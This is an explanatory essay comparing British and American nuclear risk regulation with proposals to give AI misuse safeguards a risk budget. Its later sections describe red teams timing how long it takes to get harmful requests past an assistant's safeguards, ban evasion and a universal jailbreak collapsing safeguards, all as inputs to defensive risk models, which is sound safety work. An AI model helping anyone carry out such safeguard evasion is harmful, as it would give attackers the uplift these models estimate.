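British regulators start from one person's risk of being killed in a given year. The Health and Safety Executive, then responsible for nuclear safety, set out the scheme in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the work, gives the scheme's boundaries in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation.

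| Region | Worker's yearly risk of death | Public's yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

These boundaries cover every source of risk. For death from radiation in an accident, ONR proposes boundaries of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for people on and off the site. A tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with for a benefit, provided somebody keeps it under control. A broadly acceptable risk is one that people accept as part of daily life, such as the risk of crossing the road.

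ONR calls the upper boundary the Basic Safety Level. An old plant above it may continue operating only if no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and its operator has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025) describes the lower boundary as a level that new plants should aim for where reasonably practicable. The 2026 draft would rename it the "regulatory focus level" and have inspectors treat it only as the point below which they should spend their time elsewhere, not as a target.

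British law requires operators to reduce every risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), whichever of the three regions it falls in. An operator can therefore break the law by ignoring a cheap improvement, even if the risk is already broadly acceptable. A risk may also remain unacceptable after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and ONR may then have to close the plant.

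### Pricing a safety improvement

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mining death, the Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" means. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse an improvement only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Courts have never fixed a ratio. John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station that costs might reach three times the benefit for risks to workers. He suggested about two times for low risks to the public and about ten for higher ones.

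To make the comparison, analysts express deaths in money using the value of preventing a fatality. This value is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. British government departments use a figure of roughly that size.

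Suppose an operator is considering a flood wall that would reduce the chance of a severe accident from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The plant has 30 years left to run, and the accident would kill 100 people and cause £10 billion of damage outside the site. Leaving out any discount for future years:

Accidents prevented: 0.00001 a year × 30 years = 0.0003

Harm from one accident: 100 × £2 million + £10 billion = £10.2 billion

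Expected benefit: 0.0003 × £10.2 billion = £3.06 million

With Locke's factors for the public, the operator should spend up to about £6 million if the risk is low and up to about £31 million if it is high. It should therefore build a £5 million wall in either case, but a £20 million wall only if the plant's risk is high enough within the tolerable region. The calculation supports refusing a £50 million wall, although the operator should still look for cheaper partial measures.

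Avoided deaths account for only £60,000 of the £3.06 million benefit. Almost all of it is avoided damage, so the choice of which losses to count can matter far more than the value placed on a life. ONR usually considers it appropriate to count clean-up costs and other social and economic harm outside the site. The operator may count its own lost profit as a cost, but whether it can afford the wall is irrelevant.

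ONR does not expect such a calculation for most decisions and never accepts one as sufficient by itself. Inspectors first look for "relevant good practice", the measures that are already normal among other operators and in published standards. If every comparable plant has a flood wall, an operator can't use a calculation to justify not building one unless it can show that an alternative protects people at least as well.

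The American test gives cost less weight up to a required level of safety and more weight above it. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it generally considers cost only beyond that level. It may then require an improvement at an existing plant only if the change would make the plant substantially safer and the benefit justifies the cost, without a multiplier such as Locke's. In 1983 the NRC tried out a price of $1,000 per person-rem, a unit for the total radiation dose across a population. An industry group had proposed $100, which it equated to $1 million per life saved, so the NRC's figure came to $10 million by the same conversion. The advisory committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions, and the final policy omitted the price.

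In Britain, many people in the nuclear sector blame excessive caution, cost and delay on how regulators and operators interpret "reasonably practicable", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent review for the prime minister. The taskforce recommended that ministers, instead of regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, as summarised in the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is taking forward all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

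### Why larger accidents must be rarer

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by both the frequency of each possible accident and the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Engineers now plot such limits as a frequency-consequence curve, which shows the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. The curve slopes downwards because larger accidents must be rarer.

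Part of the slope follows from multiplication. An accident that kills 1,000 people must be a thousand times rarer than one that kills one person if both are to cause the same average number of deaths per year. ONR uses similar steps for radiation doses to people outside a site. Its upper limit is 1 in 100 per year for accidents that give someone 10 to 100 millisieverts, and 1 in 1,000 per year for those that give 100 to 1,000 millisieverts. (Natural background radiation in Britain gives people two or three millisieverts a year.) For all accidents that would eventually kill 100 people or more, the proposed boundaries are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year.

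Some regulators have gone further and made the curve steeper, so that one large accident counts for more than several small ones with the same total deaths. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, which would make 1,000 deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. A stricter Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years but those with 100 or more only once in 10 million, so accidents with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

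A large accident causes harm that a count of deaths leaves out. The NRC's 1986 statement mentions evacuation, contaminated property and lost public confidence in nuclear power, and Japan had shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. One argument for treating each death equally is that if a regulator pays four times as much per life to prevent large accidents, the same money could have saved more people from small ones. The committee wanted only "a small element" of extra weight for large accidents. Aviation, by contrast, has a single limit for all catastrophic failures.

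### Defence in depth

In a reactor, as in an aircraft, a second barrier protects against errors in the estimate for the first. If one reactor's core melts once in a million years and its containment always fails, and another's core melts once in 10,000 years but its containment fails one time in a hundred, both release radioactive material once in a million years. If the engineers have underestimated the chance of melting, only the second reactor has a containment that will usually prevent a release.

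The NRC's advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that cores would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, given sabotage, earthquakes and other events that cause several failures at once. It therefore asked for separate limits on core melting and on releases. For the same reason, defence in depth, the use of successive independent barriers, remains a requirement whatever a probabilistic risk assessment shows. The NRC relies on it especially for failures that nobody has foreseen, because an analyst can't include them in the assessment.

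ONR's draft lists five levels of defence. Conservative design should prevent faults, and alarms and control systems should catch those that still happen. Safety systems should stop a fault from becoming an accident. If they fail, a fourth level limits the damage inside the plant, and the fifth is the emergency response outside it. Each level should be as independent of the others as possible. Operators must also show that accidents with a large or early release are either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

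### The method against the record

In 1978 a group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis published a review of the Reactor Safety Study. The group praised event trees and fault trees and wanted the agency to use them more. It could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of core melting was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The study overstated the risk in some ways, such as by giving operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, and understated it in others, such as by treating common-cause failures inadequately and because it may have left out some kinds of accident. The group also said that the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with meteorite strikes, described the report poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer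 considered the overall risk figure reliable.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held and little radioactive material escaped. The accident embarrassed people who had quoted the study's low risk estimates, but it supported the study's method, because Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on until then.

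The 1986 Chernobyl accident is a weaker test of probabilistic risk assessment, because engineers produced no full assessment of that Soviet design until the 1990s. The operators had switched off safety systems for an experiment, and the reactor's power could surge as its cooling water boiled. An event tree that assumed the operators would follow the rules would have missed the accident.

At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded nearly all the diesel generators. Three cores melted. Analysts knew this kind of sequence well, and one of the two reactors in the 1975 study had the same type of containment as the damaged units. But the analysts had underestimated the danger from the sea. In the worked example above, a flood that disabled every source of power and cooling once in 10,000 years would damage the core fifteen times as often as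 all the other paths together. The accident also forced more than 150,000 people to leave their homes, a harm the American goals omit because they count only deaths and illness. NRC staff had pointed out in 1997 that the goals did not cover contaminated land, but after Fukushima the commissioners again chose to update their cost-benefit guidance without setting a goal for it.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The 1975 study's estimate implies about one core melt in that time. There have been three, or five if each Fukushima reactor counts separately. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 8%, and the chance of five or more would be 0.4%. The NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year implies two core melts, which raises those chances to 32% and 5%.

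Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately is right for estimating how many cores melt, but the probabilities of 0.4% and 5% assume independent events, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Some critics would also count smaller accidents in which fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 in Michigan and Lucens in Switzerland and the two at Saint-Laurent in France. Adding these four brings the total to nine damaged reactors, or one per 2,200 reactor-years. Defenders of the estimates reply that several of these were early or experimental designs, that Chernobyl is weak evidence about Western reactors, and that operators have learned from each accident. They also point out that Rasmussen's team studied only two plants, both American. American reactors have had one core-damage accident in about 5,000 reactor-years since large commercial plants became common, but one event is consistent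 with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 reactor-years.

Studies of individual plants have not settled the matter either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group critical of the industry's risk studies, compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, but it fell to twice Sequoyah's after the owner's analysts redid some calculations.

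## The case for giving misuse defences a risk budget

Some researchers think AI developers now accept the risk of misuse much as American nuclear regulators accepted the risk of a meltdown before 1975, without knowing how large it is. Since no known safeguard stops every attack, releasing a highly capable model always carries some risk of misuse. Withholding the model, however, would mostly deprive people who have legitimate uses for it. These researchers want developers to estimate how much harm the attacks that get past safeguards will cause, and to compare that estimate with a limit agreed in advance.

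An attack success rate describes only the safeguard, so a rate of 1% may be good enough for a model that adds little to what a search engine provides, but far too high for one that could guide a beginner through making a weapon. A limit on expected harm covers both cases and gives outsiders specific estimates to dispute, such as how many people would try to misuse the model.

### Limits on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes the general case for such limits. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a regulator might require that a new system raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. Developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which trigger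 stricter safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

The wording of a risk threshold can change how much risk it allows. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a "0.01% increase" in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. Suppose the original risk was 1% a year. An increase of 0.01 percentage points would add one chance in 10,000 a year, whereas an increase of 0.01% of the original risk would add one in a million.

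A limit on added harm also requires an estimate of the harm that would happen anyway. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) aims to narrow estimates of the cost of cybercrime, which had differed by several orders of magnitude. It also describes how much AI would have to help criminals to add $1 billion or $10 billion to the total. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, an extra $1 billion is a rise of 1%, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation between years. A regulator could not enforce such a small limit by watching crime figures and would have to rely on a model of the risk.

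One argument for risk thresholds is that a company with no fixed limit can look at a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A limit also obliges the company to act on the estimate but leaves the choice of safeguards open, whereas a rule that prescribes measures may lock in poor ones. Koessler and colleagues also see serious drawbacks. Estimating the risk from AI is extremely hard, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

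A company could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk before each release and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the threshold. It could also use one indirectly, by working out which abilities would push the risk over the threshold and testing models for them. Koessler and colleagues cite American nuclear regulators as a precedent for the indirect approach. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on ability tests, and that risk estimates inform release decisions but not determine them unless the estimates become more reliable.

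They do not propose a level for the limit. Whoever sets one has to decide how much benefit justifies how much harm, whether the cost of further safeguards counts, and what to do when all these quantities are uncertain.

### Turning evasion time into expected harm

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, offer a way to make the estimate. Their model covers novices who try to cause large-scale harm, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Safeguards slow these people down, and some will give up before they get the help they need. The developer wants to know how much harm that prevents.

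A red team makes the measurement by trying to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, which specialists write to represent the help an attacker would need. Team members can attempt the requests in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's) and records the time each member has spent. When the system would have banned a member's account, the developer lets the member carry on but adds the time an attacker would have lost to the member's recorded time. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use. The developer then combines the members' results into a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, and extends it beyond the length of the test.

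The model has six inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| D | Damage per successful attempt, for example in deaths | Expert estimate |
| T | Time an attacker invests, which varies from person to person | Expert estimate |
| p(t) | Chance of success for an attacker who invests time t | Expert estimate, using tests of the model's abilities |
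| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected model | Expert estimate, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

The success curve p(t) has three versions, for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. In each case the expected harm per year is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

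where f(t) describes how many attackers invest each amount of time. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers. The uplift is the harm that the safeguarded assistant adds:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk without any assistant

To get the curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer moves each point on the unprotected curve to a later time:

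p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker makes ten requests a day, so 300 requests to an unprotected model take 30 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. An attacker who would do better without the assistant can ignore it, so the safeguarded curve should never fall below the curve for a world without AI. The formula does not ensure this, so a developer would have to add it as a separate condition.

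Clymer and colleagues' formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. This appears to be a misprint, because they define a separate no-AI curve on the same page. With the printed curve, any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make releasing the assistant look safer than not releasing it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Most of them try for only a month, but a few keep going for a year. Evading the safeguards takes two months.

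| Time invested | Share of attackers | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With a safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 7.5 | 57 | 22.5 |

With the safeguarded model, someone who invests three months spends two of them on evasion. That leaves one month of useful work, so the chance of success is 0.1%, the same as for a one-month attacker with an unprotected model. Someone who invests a year has ten useful months left and a 4% chance. The expected deaths are therefore

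10 × 1,000 × (70% × 0 + 25% × 0.1% + 5% × 4%) = 22.5

Without safeguards, the model would add 49.5 deaths a year to the 7.5 that would happen anyway. With them it adds 15, so the safeguards prevent about 70% of the added deaths. All of the remaining 15 come from the 5% of attackers who persist for a year. Red-teamers working for a month would find no successful evasion, even though about 30% of the added deaths remained.

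If the limit were ten extra deaths a year, the developer could not release this model yet. It could meet the limit by making evasion take longer. If the chance of success rises steadily between three and ten months of useful work, evasion would have to take a little over four months. The developer could also meet the limit by making a successful attack less deadly, for instance through better medical preparations. Halving the deaths per attack would reduce the uplift to 7.5 extra deaths a year. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case but point out that the same risk model could include them.

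The 70% figure does not depend on how many people attempt the attack or how many people each successful attack would kill, because both numbers cancel out. But the limit applies to the 15 deaths, and that figure changes with both numbers. If experts guessed ten attempts a year when the true number was 30, the real uplift would be 45 deaths.

An average evasion time can also be misleading. Suppose half the attackers get past the safeguards immediately, perhaps because someone has sent them a jailbreak, and the other half need four months. The average is still two months, but the uplift doubles to about 30 deaths a year, because some people who spend only one or three months now get useful help. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a range of possible times with a probability for each.

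### What the estimate assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Novices can cause the harm only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they occur evenly through the year.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model, but spend longer on them.
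6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

They acknowledge that some of these are false but believe a developer can make them all conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. For the sixth, the developer can set the daily number of requests as high as any attacker could use. The second and fourth are harder, because a capable assistant might persuade more people that an attack was feasible, or help them carry out a deadlier one, and a red team that measures evasion time would learn nothing about either effect. The developer would have to guess how far to raise a and D.

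Clymer and colleagues then use the estimate in a safety case. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above the limit. To support this, the developer must show that the assistant could exceed the limit only by helping novices in the way the model describes, and that the red team's results exaggerate what novices could do. The developer must also show that it will respond to new weaknesses in time and that nobody will remove the safeguards.

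The evidence about the red team is fairly concrete. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. They may not own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a release. Several of the other claims, including those about the choice of requests and the inputs to the model, rest mainly on expert judgement, so a precise estimate of evasion time would not make the final figure precise.

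### Monitoring after release

Evasion times measured before release soon go out of date. Many more people can then look for weaknesses, and someone who means no harm may publish a jailbreak that an attacker picks up. Clymer and colleagues would therefore have the developer follow three policies:

- Estimate the risk before release, and do not release the assistant if it exceeds the limit.
- Keep the red team working after release, with months to search and the freedom to use any jailbreak that attackers could find or buy.
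- If the estimate is heading above the limit, bring it down within a month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards to find out whether responding within a month is quick enough. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The risk then rises gradually, because attackers with full access still need time to finish their work. With the inputs they chose, the annual risk crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have up to two months to notice the jailbreak.

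The three-month delay depends on those inputs, and the authors call the one-month response time arbitrary. They also assume the jailbreak does not change how often people attempt an attack, although a well-publicised jailbreak could attract people who had given up or never tried. The delay would be shorter for a harm that takes less work. In the worked example, people who invest only a month account for 7 of the 49.5 deaths that an unprotected model would add, and some of them could succeed before the developer responded.

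Harms that take only days to cause remain an open problem, because a one-month response would be too slow. Harms that can be reached by many different routes are also difficult, because no set of requests can represent every route. One remedy is to test the requests that should be easiest to get past the safeguards. If skilled red-team members fail at those, attackers will probably fail at the rest.

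Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Cautious inputs help, but a developer that overstated every input might keep restricting a safe model, and its staff might stop taking the warnings seriously.

### Finding the routes to harm

The safety case covers one route to harm, so someone must first have looked for others. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic search in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors consider what harm could come from each of a system's abilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace each route through society as well as through the software, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card for whoever must decide about the system.

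Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a modern AI model, unlike a nuclear plant, does not divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with retraining or a new release, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. They therefore ask assessors for broad bands of probability and severity instead of exact figures. A probability band might run from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

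Assessors estimate how likely a harmful scenario is by multiplying three probabilities: that the model has the necessary ability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Giving each probability as a range avoids false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply the ranges. Suppose they put the first probability between 10% and 100%, the second between 1% and 10%, and the third between 0.1% and 1%. The result could be from one in a million to one in 1,000. If the limit were one in 10,000, the assessment could not show whether the model met it. The assessment could still help a developer choose which of several hazards to study first.

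### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have gone further towards exact figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists that paper among the few publications that have become a foundation for the field. The researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. To get the chance of success, they split an attack into steps and multiply the probability of each, given that the attacker has completed the one before.

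In an invented case, 100 gangs each make 20 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, so 6% of attacks succeed. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is

100 × 20 × 6% × $200,000 = $24 million a year

If AI raises each step's success rate by ten percentage points and brings in 50 more gangs, the chance of success doubles to 12% and the damage triples to $72 million. These modest changes have a large effect because the factors are multiplied together. SaferAI's researchers can estimate how AI affects every factor, whereas Clymer and colleagues treat the number of attempts and the damage per success as fixed.

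They first estimated the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, drawing on past incidents and published statistics. To see whether expert review would catch bad numbers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve security test problems up to a stated difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were in that range. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

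*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute these falls partly to how they produced the estimates, so the falls are weak evidence that AI hinders such attackers.

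Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small companies. Collecting their estimates took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a shorter account of SaferAI's work. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware case, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and it predicted much smaller increases in total damage than the human experts did. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

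GovAI researchers Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied a narrower question in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which covers malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the most advanced kinds of exploit. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This was a pilot survey about a hypothetical ability, so the results show how much would be at stake if a model had it, not how likely any model is to have it.

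SaferAI's figures do not account for safeguards. The researchers assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI, because determined attackers could get past the safeguards on even the best models. They suggest that future versions include the probability that an attacker gains access. In the invented case, AI adds $48 million a year. Safeguards that kept out three quarters of the gangs would reduce this to $12 million, provided the gangs that got through were no more dangerous than the rest. Clymer and colleagues' approach suits persistent attackers better, because it accounts for attackers gaining access by spending more time.

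The SaferAI method also offers a way to divide an overall limit among particular kinds of attack. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, and gangs like these accounted for a fiftieth of the risk. Their share of the budget would be $20 million, and the safeguards would have to keep out at least 58% of them. British aviation regulators similarly divided a total accident rate among a hundred failure conditions. The AI regulator would also have to decide whether the $1 billion covered one model or every model that criminals could use.

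### Whether the breakdown improves the estimate

A critic of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that multiplying estimates for each step works better than asking experts directly how much damage an AI model will cause. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals may try it, and victims with large losses will improve their defences. A risk model with fixed defences and separate factors misses both effects. Experts may also agree on the narrow questions only because the researchers already made the most disputable choices when designing the risk model.

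SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones leave each expert imagining a different scenario. They also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single total would not show. But they conceded that they had not tested which approach was more accurate, and they have not yet checked their models against real incidents. The breakdown is useful to a developer deciding which safeguard to improve, even if the total is wrong, but the critic's objection is stronger for a risk budget, which needs the total to be roughly right.

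SaferAI's researchers defend their early figures more broadly by pointing to the history of nuclear power. When work began on the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The researchers hope that their figures, like that study's, will be useful even if the totals turn out to be wrong, because critics will have specific assumptions to correct.

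But nuclear regulators never relied on the probabilities alone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and concluded that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want AI regulation to do the same, with developers modelling the risks, independent experts auditing that modelling and regulators comparing the results with limits set beforehand. But they doubt that developers can yet offer strong guarantees, because the inner workings of today's AI models are hard to interpret. They call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

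## The case for guarantees, or for withholding what cannot be guaranteed

A risk budget allows for some successful attacks, which is reasonable for harms that people can recover from. It is much less reassuring if the first success could start a pandemic, because nobody can take back a virus that is already spreading. Some researchers therefore want developers to withhold a model, or its dangerous abilities, unless they can show that such a failure is all but impossible.

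The two positions differ most when the risk estimate is uncertain. In the earlier example of an AI risk assessment, the estimate ranged from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the limit was one in 10,000. The middle of that range, counting in powers of ten, is about one in 30,000, so a developer that went by its best estimate could release the model. A developer that had to guarantee safety would use the top of the range, which is ten times the limit, and wait for better evidence.

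### Compton's limit

The MIRI essay of December 2025 bases its argument on industrial practice, where a well-run oil company may shut down a whole plant if it finds a severe risk that it can't reduce even temporarily. The "guarantee" of safety that the essay calls for from mature industries means enough confidence that the risk is below an accepted level, not zero risk.

The essay takes its threshold for a risk to everyone from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill everybody on Earth. According to the account the essay quotes, physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the probability turned out to be higher than 3 in 1,000,000. The scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate that probability.

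Nobody can do a similar calculation for advanced AI, so the essay uses a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Even 5% is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. The writer concedes that the survey figure covers a whole field, not one project in one year, and that the comparison ignores the benefits of AI. The writer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, the two measures together would leave a risk of at best 50 in a million, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

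The essay is mainly about extinction caused by a hostile superintelligence, which the writer thinks people can prevent but not contain. It lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the lesser problems that people should try to mitigate. Anyone who applies its argument to misuse therefore has to show that a particular misuse is also irreversible and its probability hard to estimate. This is easier for an engineered pandemic than for most cybercrime, where victims can usually restore their systems.

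### Proof instead of testing

Some computer scientists hope that mathematical proof could give AI developers the kind of confidence that physics gave Compton's colleagues. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that even the most intelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. They want powerful software to carry a proof that it meets a written specification, and computer chips and other machines to reject software that lacks one. Even if a proof is very hard to find, checking it takes little computation, so people could safely use proofs found by an AI system they don't trust.

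Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a deadly virus. Under their proposal, the design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require a proof before operating. They claim that this approach could eliminate misuse. AI would discover useful methods and turn them into ordinary code that a computer could check, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of today's language models too messy to verify.

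Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

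In automated medical research, for example, the specification could limit how harmful a proposed molecule may be. The world model would predict each molecule's effects on the body, and the verifier would have to show that no proposal exceeded the limit. The result would be only as good as the world model. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. They also give a simple formula for the effect of such errors. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

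(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is at least 99.9% reliable over 1,000 steps, but the formula gives a lower bound of only 37% over a million steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept probabilistic guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of violating the specification. Without a proof, they would accept an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing. They suggest that society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, much like the curves that nuclear engineers use. Most advocates of risk budgets would also be satisfied if a developer proved that its model had less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster.

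The remaining disagreement is largely about evidence. Advocates of budgets would act on red-team results and expert estimates, but Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify high confidence because testers may miss serious failures. They compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

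### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple to develop these ideas. One part was meant to produce a general-purpose workflow for building AI systems with safety guarantees, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists it as cancelled. In a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director described the decision to stop choosing a team for that part and instead expand work on tools for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware.

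ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 paper. Since May 2026, the programme's plan has been to develop these tools further and apply them to cybersecurity, a change ARIA presents as a response to the rapid progress of the most advanced AI. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work much faster than before.

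*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification ninth in importance on its agenda for the field. It predicts that AI coding agents will reduce the labour needed to prove software correct, which used to take a small number of specialists a great deal of work. It also acknowledges that proofs can secure many components of an AI system but cannot remove every risk.

This work could still help against misuse. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a rule barring anyone without valid credentials from entering a computer is quite easy to write formally. Software that provably followed such a rule would make it harder to steal a model or take over a customer's account. But the proof would not show whether the model's answer to a question about viruses was dangerous.

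### Defining harmful help

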